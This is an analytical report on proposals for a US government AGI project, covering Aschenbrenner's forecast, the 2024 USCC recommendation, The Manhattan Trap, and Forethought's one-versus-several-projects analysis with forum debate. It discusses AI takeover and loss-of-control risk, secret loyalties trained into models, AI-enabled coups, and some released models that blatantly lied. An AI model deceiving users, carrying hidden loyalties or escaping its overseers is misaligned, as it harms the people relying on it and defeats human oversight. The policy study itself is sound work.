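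In principle, a state project is more accountable than a company, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, Congress can cut off the project's money, and courts can order officials to stop. But companies today answer to a government that is separate from them. Prosecutors can investigate a company, regulators can restrict it, and employees can leave for a rival. If the president ran the only project, the Justice Department officials who might investigate it would report to him, and its researchers would have given up some of their freedom to leave.

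Aschenbrenner's own footnote is the most serious problem for his argument. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks that have protected the country. But if AI lets a company's chief executive seize power without the help of employees, it could let a president do so without the help of generals. The Constitution's long record is therefore weaker evidence about a government that no longer needs the generals' cooperation.

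Speed is another problem. Aschenbrenner rejected ordinary regulation because it would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. But lawsuits take months or years, Congress generally sets budgets annually, and a presidential term lasts four years. If regulators can't keep up, judges and congressional committees probably can't either.

The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than he suggested. The chain of command for a launch was built for speed and does little to restrain the president, who can order one without anyone else's consent. Nuclear weapons are also of little use for governing people at home, whereas superintelligence could read their messages, plan arrests and run government departments.

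Aschenbrenner's argument works best if one company pulls far ahead of everyone else. The choice is then between a chief executive and a president, whose office at least has legal limits. If several companies stay close together, they can check one another and the government can regulate them all. He expected two or three leading developers as costs rose, but he would probably answer that they would not stay level for long once AI began to automate research.

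### The forecast in late 2026

By early October 2026 the government had not merged the leading companies, which were still competing with one another. The forecast could still come true in 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists the government project as an open question and notes that national security agencies are becoming more involved. The defense secretary's threat against Anthropic showed how an official might pressure a company to do something "voluntarily".

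Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better. The same scorecard rates his forecasts of model abilities, growth in computing power and investment as on track. The scorecard and Harris's evaluation both relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for research, so they are more useful as summaries than as independent expert judgements.

The race with China looks less like Aschenbrenner's account. Readers commenting on Harris in March 2026 saw little sign that Beijing was making an all-out push for AGI. One noted that Beijing was discouraging imports of advanced Nvidia chips to help the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which would be an odd choice if it expected the next two years to be decisive. Chinese companies had nonetheless become much more competitive since 2024, and American officials could start a project because they feared a race, even if China was not racing.

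The best supported of Aschenbrenner's four premises is that companies need the state's help to protect their weights, but this does not justify merging the companies. Nobody can yet check whether superintelligence would be militarily decisive. His distrust of company chiefs seems reasonable, but it supports some kind of outside control, not control by the president in particular. The claim that the existing chain of command can be trusted with superintelligence has the least support, because the evidence for it comes from a time when governments could not act without large numbers of willing people.

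## The congressional commission's call to race for AGI, November 2024

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. This was the first recommendation in the annual report to Congress from the commission, which advises lawmakers on how trade with China affects national security.

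### What the commission recommended

The recommendation takes up only a few lines of the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). Besides creating the programme, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". It would also direct the defense secretary to give a "DX Rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

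Congress normally funds the government a year at a time, and agencies need special permission to sign contracts that run for several years. Such contracts help companies that must build data centres and power supplies long before they earn anything from them. They also make it harder for Congress to change its mind, because the government usually owes a company compensation if it cancels one. Authority to sign them would therefore weaken Congress's control of the budget, which is one of the main ways it could restrain a national project.

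A DX rating is the highest priority under the Defense Production Act's rules. Most military orders carry the lower DO rating, which still puts them ahead of civilian work. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few urgent programmes, such as the mine-resistant vehicles it rushed to Iraq in 2007. A chipmaker with a DX order from the AGI programme would have to fill it before most orders for military aircraft. The rating alone would not give one project all the country's advanced chips, which would take either enormous orders or the Act's largely untested power to allocate supplies.

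The commission did not say whether there should be one project or several. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had with industry, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Congress could therefore have followed the recommendation by paying several competing companies, which would be much closer to ordinary defence procurement than to forced consolidation. But a president could also have used the same authority to give all the contracts to one company.

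The recommendation does not provide for any oversight of the programme, such as an inspector, reports to Congress or limits on who could use the finished system. Elsewhere in the same list, the commission did ask for the Commerce Department to tell congressional committees within 30 days when it licensed exports to blacklisted companies, and for the executive branch to be more accountable to Congress for its economic policy towards China. Lawmakers could have added safeguards while drafting a bill, and congressional committees already oversee defence contracts, but the commission asked for more executive authority over AGI without asking for any new check on it.

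The commission also defined AGI inconsistently. It described systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, which is roughly the usual meaning, but added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The ambiguity affects when the programme would end, because a president could declare the first goal met and close it, or keep the money and priority ratings for years while pursuing the second.

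### What Congress did with it

The commission can recommend an AGI programme but cannot fund one or order an agency to start one. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) says all 12 members voted to approve it, and lists the AGI programme first among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. The vote was on the whole report, so it doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that the commission's proposals "are often not acted upon", but thought the incoming Trump administration might take up some of them. Another of the ten proposals was to end the duty-free treatment of parcels worth less than $800. President Trump suspended the exemption in 2025, and Congress voted to repeal it.

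The AGI programme had no such success. In February 2025 the commissioners were still taking the report around to lawmakers and officials, and Axios reported that Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill. Congress had not set up an AGI programme by early October 2026. The nearest thing to one is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI in scientific research. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it aims to speed up science and leaves the race for AGI to the companies.

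The commission's emphasis also changed. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) starts with a proposal to combine the agencies that enforce export controls and sanctions into one body that would report directly to a single cabinet official or the president, "unencumbered by the interagency processes". The list also includes a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. One recommendation on advanced technology competition with China is in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it concerns AGI.

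### The missing evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, replied the same day that the report did not support this. In nearly 800 pages he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the recommendations. He noted that China's 2017 plan for AI set a goal of leading the world by 2030, but its targets for the industry's size were only slightly more ambitious than market forecasts. The plan did not mention a system that would transform the balance of power.

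Lovely also pointed out mistakes that suggested the commission did not know the subject well. The report referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, although the Soviets turned out to have four.

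USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, supports Lovely on the main point. According to its key findings, the United States leads in AI models and total computing power, and leads with its partners in advanced chips, while China is having "mixed success" in AI. The findings also describe Chinese work on military uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and data processing. They give good reason to worry about Chinese competition, but they aren't evidence that China is racing to build AGI.

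One reader objected that a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed many people's views. The commission may also have had secret evidence, since it received classified briefings and put some of what it learned in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account makes this less likely, because it is an argument for acting without evidence. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them.

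Preparing for a danger before there is proof can make sense, and spying on AI laboratories is difficult, but Kuiken's argument would justify racing no matter what China was doing. It also leaves out the possibility that an American programme would cause the race it was meant to win, which Forethought later examined.

Later evidence has not shown that the commission was right about China. *Two Loops* (March 2026), a USCC staff paper that repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, described China as using open models to collect industrial data from its factories and warned that this could give it an advantage even without the best chips. This strategy may well be a serious threat to American industry, but it aims to spread AI through China's economy, which is different from racing to be first to AGI.

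When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. This doesn't answer the question, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Kuiken also treated the government as a single owner. He preferred "American democracy", but did not say which officials would control the system or how Congress and the courts would restrain them.

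### Regret on the safety forums

The recommendation upset many people who worked on AI safety, and some blamed their own field. One commenter on a forum popular with the field wrote that "we contributed to this", and called the field's members careless and self-aggrandising. Aschenbrenner came from that community, and several commenters thought it had helped to form his ideas and bring him influence. Another said that the safety movement had spent years telling people that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, so some were always going to conclude that they should build it first.

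Others disagreed. One pointed out that Aschenbrenner's mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race. Another asked whether people who believed AGI would be powerful ought to have lied about it. The dispute extended to export controls on chips. Many of the field's policy specialists had supported them, but critics said they were a hostile act that pushed China towards a race of its own.

It is uncertain how much the essays influenced the commission. Its report was current as of October 2024, so the commissioners had time to read them. But its hearing on emerging technologies took place in February, four months before the essays came out, and Kuiken took credit for proposing the idea. The commission might have reached the same conclusion without them, since Washington had worried about Chinese technology for years. The stronger criticism is of the field's message in general, because a government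 persuaded that a technology will decide the balance of power can be expected to want that technology.

The comments were mostly about an arms race, and hardly anyone asked who in the United States would control the winning system. A comment under *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) on the forum LessWrong did point out the broad contracting authority.

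### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024) gave a fuller answer a month later in *The Manhattan Trap*. Futerman had already argued in June that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help cause a race. In the paper, he and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, accepted the assumptions behind the case for racing and asked what else would follow from them.

Katzke and Futerman identified two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. This would require its abilities to arrive in a sudden leap, since otherwise other countries could keep up, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about the survival of their states. Katzke and Futerman did not claim that either assumption is true, but argued that someone who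 believes both should be afraid to race, because a race could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

Futerman had already warned that China might start a war by attacking an American project before the project could make Chinese nuclear weapons useless. China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman thought the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could win, but that would require a close race with no time to spare for safety.

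Spies make the problem worse for the United States. If they can steal the research, China keeps up and the project gains little, but if security is good enough to stop them, China has more reason to attack.

This is a strong argument against racing openly for a decisive advantage, but its assumptions also create a problem. An attacker needs to know when to act, and a more sudden leap gives less warning. China might therefore see enormous data centres for years without knowing which model was dangerous, and would have to risk war with a nuclear power on a guess. Some governments would attack early, but others would wait too long.

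The same assumptions make loss of control more serious. A system that could defeat every army in the world would be catastrophic if it stopped obeying its makers. It would also be harder to control, because a sudden leap in ability leaves researchers little time to test whether their methods still work, and competition encourages them to spend that time making the system more capable. The severity of losing control follows directly from the assumptions, while the added difficulty of control is plausible but depends on how well control methods carry over to much more capable systems, which nobody knows yet.

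### Does an advantage abroad become an advantage at home?

Katzke and Futerman argued that even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could destroy American democracy. If it gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. Those people might be the leaders of a company, the head of a project or members of the national security establishment. A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

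This doesn't follow from military advantage alone. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but President Truman did not become any more able to rule without Congress. A few generals can't use the American armed forces' overwhelming superiority over civilians to stage a coup, since they would need the cooperation of thousands of people who might refuse. If superintelligence only helped the United States find enemy submarines and shoot down missiles, it would strengthen the country abroad but give its controllers little extra power at home.

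The argument also needs three premises that are easy to overlook because superintelligence seems to imply them. The system must be able to govern and police as well as win wars. It must obey its controllers even when their orders are illegal. And the controllers must have exclusive access, so that Congress, the courts, the states and the rest of the armed forces have nothing comparable. The first premise is very likely true if "superintelligence" means what it usually does. The other two depend on how people build the system and who is allowed to use it.

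Katzke and Futerman compared superintelligence to a soldier who should refuse illegal orders. They thought it would need moral or constitutional principles that its operators could not override. But they doubted that a race would leave enough time to work these out, since it would mean building the system quickly, in secret and without public input.

The secrecy here is consistent with their claim that China would notice the project. The Manhattan Project showed that a government can hide a project from its own citizens much better than from foreign spies. Chinese satellites could see an AGI project's data centres even if Congress didn't know what was running in them.

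Their argument is too cautious in one respect. Using superintelligence against China means overcoming a nuclear power that is prepared to fight back. A president who wanted to seize power at home would already command the government and would face no nuclear deterrent. He might need a much less capable system than Katzke and Futerman had in mind, especially if many officials were willing to help. Later work on AI-enabled coups examines how this might happen. So someone can reject the idea that superintelligence would decide wars and still worry about who controls an American project.

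None of this shows that an American victory would be as bad for democracy as a Chinese one. If an American project had even a fair chance of leaving the Constitution intact, many Americans would prefer it to losing the race. The argument is stronger if the alternative is an agreement that neither country will build superintelligence, because that would avoid both risks. It therefore matters a great deal whether such an agreement is possible.

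### The game theory of racing

Katzke and Futerman thought that the dangers of superintelligence put the United States and China in a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, and races only because it fears that the other will. People who favour racing often assume that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

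They illustrated this with a payoff table that does not match their description. If the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row, as is usual, a country that holds back gets 10 if its rival does too and 2 if its rival races. A country that races gets 0 if its rival holds back and 1 if both race. Holding back is therefore better whatever its rival does, so there would be no dilemma and no need for trust or inspections.

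They probably swapped the payoffs for the cases in which only one country races. With those corrected, the payoffs to the United States are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 2 | 1 |

The best choice now depends on what China is likely to do. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/9 (about 11 per cent). Above that threshold, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race.

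This seems to support the paper's claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being the only country to hold back, only one point worse than a race. Katzke and Futerman themselves assumed that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If we change that payoff to −20 and keep the other numbers, the threshold rises from 11 to 72 per cent. If racing alone is also worth 9, because the winner expects to avoid war and keep control of its AI, the threshold is about 95 per cent.

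The general formula is *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race alongside the rival, and *b* is how much better it is to hold back together than to race ahead alone. The gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing does not determine the threshold. That gap is 9 in all three examples, while the threshold ranges from 11 to 95 per cent. The paper says that the threshold falls as the gap widens, which can happen but need not. If *b* is negative, because a country would rather win alone than have both hold back, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice.

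Inspections can help a country reach the threshold. Suppose the United States thinks there is an even chance that China will keep an agreement, and that inspectors would catch a cheater 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that China is complying rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. That would be enough for the second version of the game but not for the third.

Katzke and Futerman were optimistic that inspections could work, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They also thought such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That second claim is more doubtful, because companies use their largest data centres both to train their best models and to serve customers. Inspectors might need to check what the computers were doing, which would be more intrusive and could expose commercial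 and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that they would be less optimistic if researchers learned to train superintelligence with fewer chips or spread the work over many sites.

The model also leaves out the danger of a coup, although the paper lists it as a reason not to race. It assumes that a state cares about its survival, but a state can survive as a dictatorship. In the paper's example, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if it didn't, which it considers just as bad. It therefore decides to build. But there might also be a 15 per cent chance that the people in charge of a controllable American system would use it to seize power. Anyone who thinks this is equally bad should then put the total risk of building at 10 per cent plus 15 per cent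 of the remaining 90, or 23.5 per cent, and would prefer the 20 per cent risk from China.

The people who make the decision may value the outcomes differently. A president who expects to control the winning system might value racing alone at 12, even if it is worth only 2 to the country. He would then race even if he were certain that China would hold back. The more likely an American project is to concentrate power, the less safe it is to assume that its leaders want what is best for the country. An agreement between states would have to hold even if leaders had personal reasons to break it.

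### Domestic power in two later papers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025, also expected countries to attack each other's AI projects, but argued that the threat of attack could keep the peace by deterring any country from seeking a decisive advantage. Rivals could sabotage such an attempt with spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and opposed an American Manhattan Project partly because it would invite such attacks.

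*Superintelligence Strategy* focused on three dangers, which were rival states, terrorists and loss of control. It gave much less attention to the possibility that Americans would misuse an American system against other Americans. Foreign sabotage could help in that case, since it would also stop a would-be dictator from building superintelligence. But foreign governments would act to protect themselves, and they might tolerate a system that could help a president control his own country as long as it did not threaten their nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage would also give the president a good excuse to hide the project's work from Congress and the public.

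*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) cites the commission's recommendation as part of the race narrative. It also lists three dangers for a country that races, which might be overtaken, start a war or lose control of its AI. The list does not include a seizure of power at home.

The paper's argument about war doesn't depend on superintelligence being decisive. Governments might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons because people would have too little time to decide. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and be willing to fight. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects nuclear forces. But it argues that governments might still attack in a crisis because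 they feared he was wrong. This makes its case for avoiding a race easier to accept than the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, which applies only if superintelligence would be decisive.

Rendall and his co-authors also thought that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States still has time to avoid provoking China into racing. They wanted the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and in cooperation with others.

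Of the three papers, only *The Manhattan Trap* makes domestic power one of its main reasons not to race. This may be because research on arms races usually treats each country as a single actor. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped control might take that place instead. A small group of Americans could also end up there, with the rest of the country below them.

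## Forethought's comparison of one project with several, December 2024

Two weeks after the commission called for a race to AGI, the research organisation Forethought published Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's comparison of a single American project with several competing ones. Hadshar and Davidson thought nobody had analysed the choice in enough detail. They called their work a rough research note and warned that they were less confident than usual in its conclusions.

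Forethought used "centralising" to mean either merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Davidson later defined it more precisely, saying that development is centralised when only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Requiring a regulator to approve each large training run would not centralise development under this definition, because several companies could still build comparable systems. Forethought treated "Western" as meaning American, since Google DeepMind has most of its data centres in the United States and Forethought expected no serious AGI developers outside the United States and China.

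Hadshar and Davidson compared the two arrangements on racing, concentration of power and information security (here, mainly keeping thieves away from the model weights).

### Racing

A single project would remove the pressure that makes rival companies neglect safety, though teams inside it might still race each other. Hadshar and Davidson thought the safety gain could be modest, because regulation can also restrain companies and competition sometimes rewards caution. Companies have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

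Readers on the forum LessWrong doubted this. Scher, one of the most persistent critics, had seen no "race to the top" on safety in the previous year. He thought the companies' safety policies were weak, and some companies had none. He became more pessimistic in 2025, after several companies released models that blatantly lied and customers, including him, switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better. He had also become more worried about racing, and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

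The race with China is harder to assess, since merging American companies would leave the Chinese ones in place. Hadshar and Davidson thought the size of the American lead mattered most. Suppose researchers need nine months to make human-level AI safe before anyone builds superintelligence. A country 12 months ahead can pause that long and still finish first, but a country six months ahead can't. Going faster now could therefore let the United States go slower later, when the danger is greatest. This works only if the government knows roughly how large its lead is and is willing to use it for safety work.

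A merged project would pool the country's chips, which should increase the US lead over China. But China might respond by merging its own companies, and might do it more efficiently. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 36 months away, a 12-month lead. If merging makes American research 25 per cent faster, the United States reaches AGI in about 19 months and its lead grows to about 17. If China also becomes 25 per cent faster, it reaches AGI in about 29 months and the lead shrinks to less than 10, because the same percentage gain saves more months for the country with further to go. On these figures, China would need to speed up by only about 15 per cent to cancel the American gain.

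The merged project might not be faster. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer separate teams would be trying new ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Hadshar and Davidson left the net effect open, but guessed that the race with China would probably intensify.

One reader asked why there shouldn't be a single project for the whole world. Hadshar thought it very unlikely that the United States and China would agree to one. Another reply pointed out that the argument for a global project is still stronger than the argument for merging American companies, because Washington can regulate racing between its own companies, but no regulator has authority over both countries.

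### How one project would concentrate power

Competing companies are among the few outsiders able to recognise wrongdoing at an AI company. If OpenAI trained a model to favour its owners, researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have the skill to find the evidence and a commercial reason to publish it. After a merger, these researchers would work for the organisation they might have exposed, which would also have all the companies' chips and staff. Hadshar and Davidson thought a merger would probably make it easier to give AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards one person or group. They also acknowledged that fierce competition can make this easier, because it gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch such biases.

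People outside the project would also lose access to advanced AI. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and more cheaply, and a company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to rivals. A single project could use a powerful system for years while everyone else had a weaker one. One reader objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Davidson replied that he was worried about the imbalance of power in the meantime, which could have lasting effects. Journalists, courts and opposition parties would be trying to check a project whose AI was far better than theirs.

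Another reader doubted that a monopolist would hold back its products. Competition between companies selling similar models drives prices down towards the cost of running them, but a project without rivals could charge far more, which would give it a strong reason to sell. Hadshar answered that the project could make its money from weaker models and keep the best ones to increase its advantage. The reader agreed that this was possible but still thought the incentive to sell would be strong. How much access people lose would then depend on whether the project needs the money, and a project funded entirely from the government's budget would need it less.

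The third mechanism is closer integration between the project and the government. Hadshar and Davidson expected AGI developers to work closely with Washington however many there were. But officials have limited time and there is only one president, so the White House can't follow every decision at five companies. It could be involved in everything at a single project, which would also gain access to resources that companies lack. The project and the government would become less independent of each other, so each would be less likely to resist an abuse by the other.

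This mechanism is less certain than it seems, because a president may be able to control a company without paying close attention to it. One commenter expected the government to take control of AGI development without merging anything. He imagined an official visiting a company and asking it to keep the government informed, which would make a formal takeover unnecessary. An official could do the same at several companies. Having several companies still helps, but only as long as they are able to refuse. Any one of them could then turn down the request, go to court or tell the press.

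Hadshar and Davidson gave two reasons to care about concentration of power. If fewer people have influence over the future, humanity is less likely to try out different ways of living and think carefully about which are best. A small group would also find it easier to seize power in the United States. If AI had made economic growth explosive by then, such a coup could lead to a permanent dictatorship or to control of the world.

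How much worse a single project would be depends partly on how concentrated power would become without one. If one company were going to pull far ahead anyway, merging the rest into it would change less. It also depends on the project's design. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson thought such rules would be less reliable than competition, because a government can repeal or ignore them, while a company that stops selling good products loses money whatever the law says. They had seen no plan for a central project that came close to solving this problem.

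They also described an odd case in which centralising would spread power more evenly. If competing American companies would otherwise get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, a slow, bureaucratic single project might leave China with enough power to prevent that. They gave this little weight because it depends on too many conditions.

### Whether one project would be harder to rob

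A single project would have fewer security systems to break into than several projects, and more money and government help to protect them. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expected its model weights to be harder to steal, other things being equal. But foreign spies would also have more reason to try, and might start before the defences were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the size of an organisation. Hadshar gave the example of the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000, which would leave one organisation to protect instead of three but more than triple the number of people who might be spies.

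One reader, Scher, replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and illustrated this with made-up numbers. If a hacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a central project, and splitting the effort between three companies reduces the chance against each to 33 per cent, the chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.67^3, or about 70 per cent. For the three companies to be as safe as the central project, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

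This calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and the three models equally valuable. Neither assumption is quite right, and the third-place company's model, for example, may not be worth much to a thief. Scher admitted that the second assumption was unrealistic, but pointed out that people who want several projects to balance each other need it too. Companies can check one another only if their models are about equally good, and then a thief can choose the company with the worst security.

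Hadshar answered that several projects don't need to be as secure as one, as long as they are secure enough. She expected the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps the fifth. That expectation is reasonable but unproven, and she and Davidson said in the paper that they were not security experts.

Another commenter questioned the claim that a central project would attract more serious attacks. He argued for comparing the two arrangements at the same level of capability, not on the same date, and said that a model of a given ability is worth the same to China whoever owns it. Davidson replied that the decision to centralise would alarm China, since it would show that Washington considered AGI decisive. China might see a project created mainly for safety differently, but Hadshar thought beating China was the much more likely motive.

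Centralising might make models harder to steal but give China more reason to try. Hadshar and Davidson therefore concluded that it was more likely to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and weaker states than from Chinese intelligence.

### "Probably net bad"

Hadshar and Davidson were most confident that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, and wrote that anyone very confident it would be good "shouldn't be". They tentatively guessed that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They thought the possible benefits were too small to compensate, since regulators could limit racing between American companies and the government could secure several projects.

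They listed the ways in which this guess might be wrong:

- Only a central project may be able to protect its weights well enough.
- Regulation may fail to stop reckless racing between American companies, since good rules are difficult to write for such a new field.
- China may not speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks chips, in which case a central project would increase the American lead.
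- Someone may design a central project that reliably shares its AI and resists a coup.
- AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end civilisation, may be so likely and so bad that it outweighs the danger from concentrated power.
- The government may be able to create a very good central project, or may only be able to achieve a bad version of several projects.
- Centralisation may be harder to avoid than they thought.

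Hadshar and Davidson's sixth point was that the same government would either run a central project or regulate the companies, and a government that does one job well would probably do the other well too. It is therefore a mistake to compare a well-run project with badly regulated companies, as supporters of a central project tend to do, or the reverse, as opponents tend to do. Hadshar and Davidson thought the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects.

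### How takeover risk can reverse the verdict

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI at less than 10 per cent, which they said was lower than many other people's estimates. They had not modelled how this estimate affected their conclusion, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows that the effect can be large.

Suppose that with several projects, a small group seizes power in 5 per cent of the cases in which humans keep control of AI, and that a single project doubles this to 10 per cent. Suppose also that a single project reduces the chance of AI takeover by a fifth, and that takeover and dictatorship are equally bad. The total chance of either disaster is then:

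| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Total risk, several projects | Total risk, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 38.8% |

Several projects are safer in the first case, and a single project is safer in the second. The two options are equally safe when the chance of AI takeover is about 22 per cent. A higher estimate favours the single project partly because cutting a large risk by a fifth removes more risk than cutting a small one by a fifth. It also makes a coup matter less, because nobody can use AI to seize power if the AI has already taken over. One commenter made this second point and thought the whole argument depended on the low estimate.

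Someone who thinks dictatorship is only half as bad as an AI takeover would switch to a single project at about 12 per cent instead of 22. Hadshar doubted that a human dictatorship is clearly better than an AI takeover, and thought some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

How much a single project would reduce takeover risk still matters more to the calculation than the estimate of the risk itself. If a single project reduces the risk by only a twentieth, the chance of takeover has to exceed about 53 per cent for a single project to be safer. If it doesn't reduce the risk at all, several projects are safer whatever the estimate. Hadshar argued similarly in her reply that even with a much higher estimate, centralising might not help, because it could make the race with China worse. People who expect AI to escape control therefore also need a reason to think one project would be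 better at preventing it before concluding that they should want one.

### More projects, more chances of a misaligned system

Scher made a version of the argument that each extra developer adds another chance of losing control, even if nobody is racing. He compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. He wanted one cautious project to inspect each ball, use any aligned system to improve alignment research, and draw again only when it was confident of the result.

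The argument depends on his claim that one misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent. He thought attackers have the advantage over defenders because people die easily and give in to threats against their families. He also noted that assassins have killed about 8 per cent of American presidents in office. These examples make the claim plausible, but they involve people attacking people, and are weak evidence of how well one AI system could defend against another.

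Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. She was less afraid of a misaligned system if powerful aligned systems existed alongside it than if it had no rivals. Davidson went further and argued that "one good apple saves the bunch", because a single responsible company could find a way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, which almost nobody had in December 2024. It could also show that a safe way of working was commercially viable, so other companies could no longer use doubts about viability as an excuse.

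Scher thought the first of these, if it happened, had a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk, the second a 30 per cent chance and the third a 20 per cent chance. But he doubted that a company would give a valuable solution to its competitors. Davidson answered that even a company that kept its solution secret could use its aligned AI to test other companies' systems.

Both men could appeal to the same arithmetic. Suppose each project has a 40 per cent chance of building an aligned system and a 60 per cent chance of failing. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one success rises to about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6^5), and the chance of at least one failure rises to about 99 per cent (1 − 0.4^5). Five projects are therefore better than one if a single success can protect everyone, but worse if a single failure is enough to ruin everything.

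Davidson thought that one success would matter more at the time and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. That is a large concession, because a project run by a few people would also be most dangerous once its AI was that capable, so the best arguments for and against a single project apply to the same period.

Scher and Davidson also disagreed about whether strict regulation is a form of centralisation. Scher thought development is already centralised if one authority decides who can train which models, and how. Davidson disagreed because several companies would still have the technology. He and Hadshar had suggested making companies get a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. Such a body would be powerful, and could favour one company by refusing the others, but it would have no model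 of its own to use against anyone.

### Would a central project be slower?

One commenter, whom another reader identified as John Wentworth, thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important consideration, that centralising would probably slow AI progress massively. They had mentioned bureaucracy, but only as a reason the United States might lose its lead. For someone who thinks researchers need more time to solve alignment, a slow project is an advantage. Davidson accepted that this was a reasonable position, but he preferred a competent project that deliberately put its effort into reducing the risks over one that bureaucracy slowed indiscriminately.

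The commenters argued about whether history supports the prediction. The Manhattan Project was fast, but Wentworth replied that hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so there was nothing to centralise. He thought fusion energy was a better comparison. There were many fusion projects in the 1960s, until supporters of large doughnut-shaped reactors called tokamaks won most of the government money and research into other designs nearly stopped. Another reader thought he had cause and effect backwards, and that fusion had stalled because it needed magnets, materials and electronics that did not exist yet. AI is more like fusion than the bomb in that many teams were already working on it, but AI companies can earn money from customers, which fusion researchers never could.

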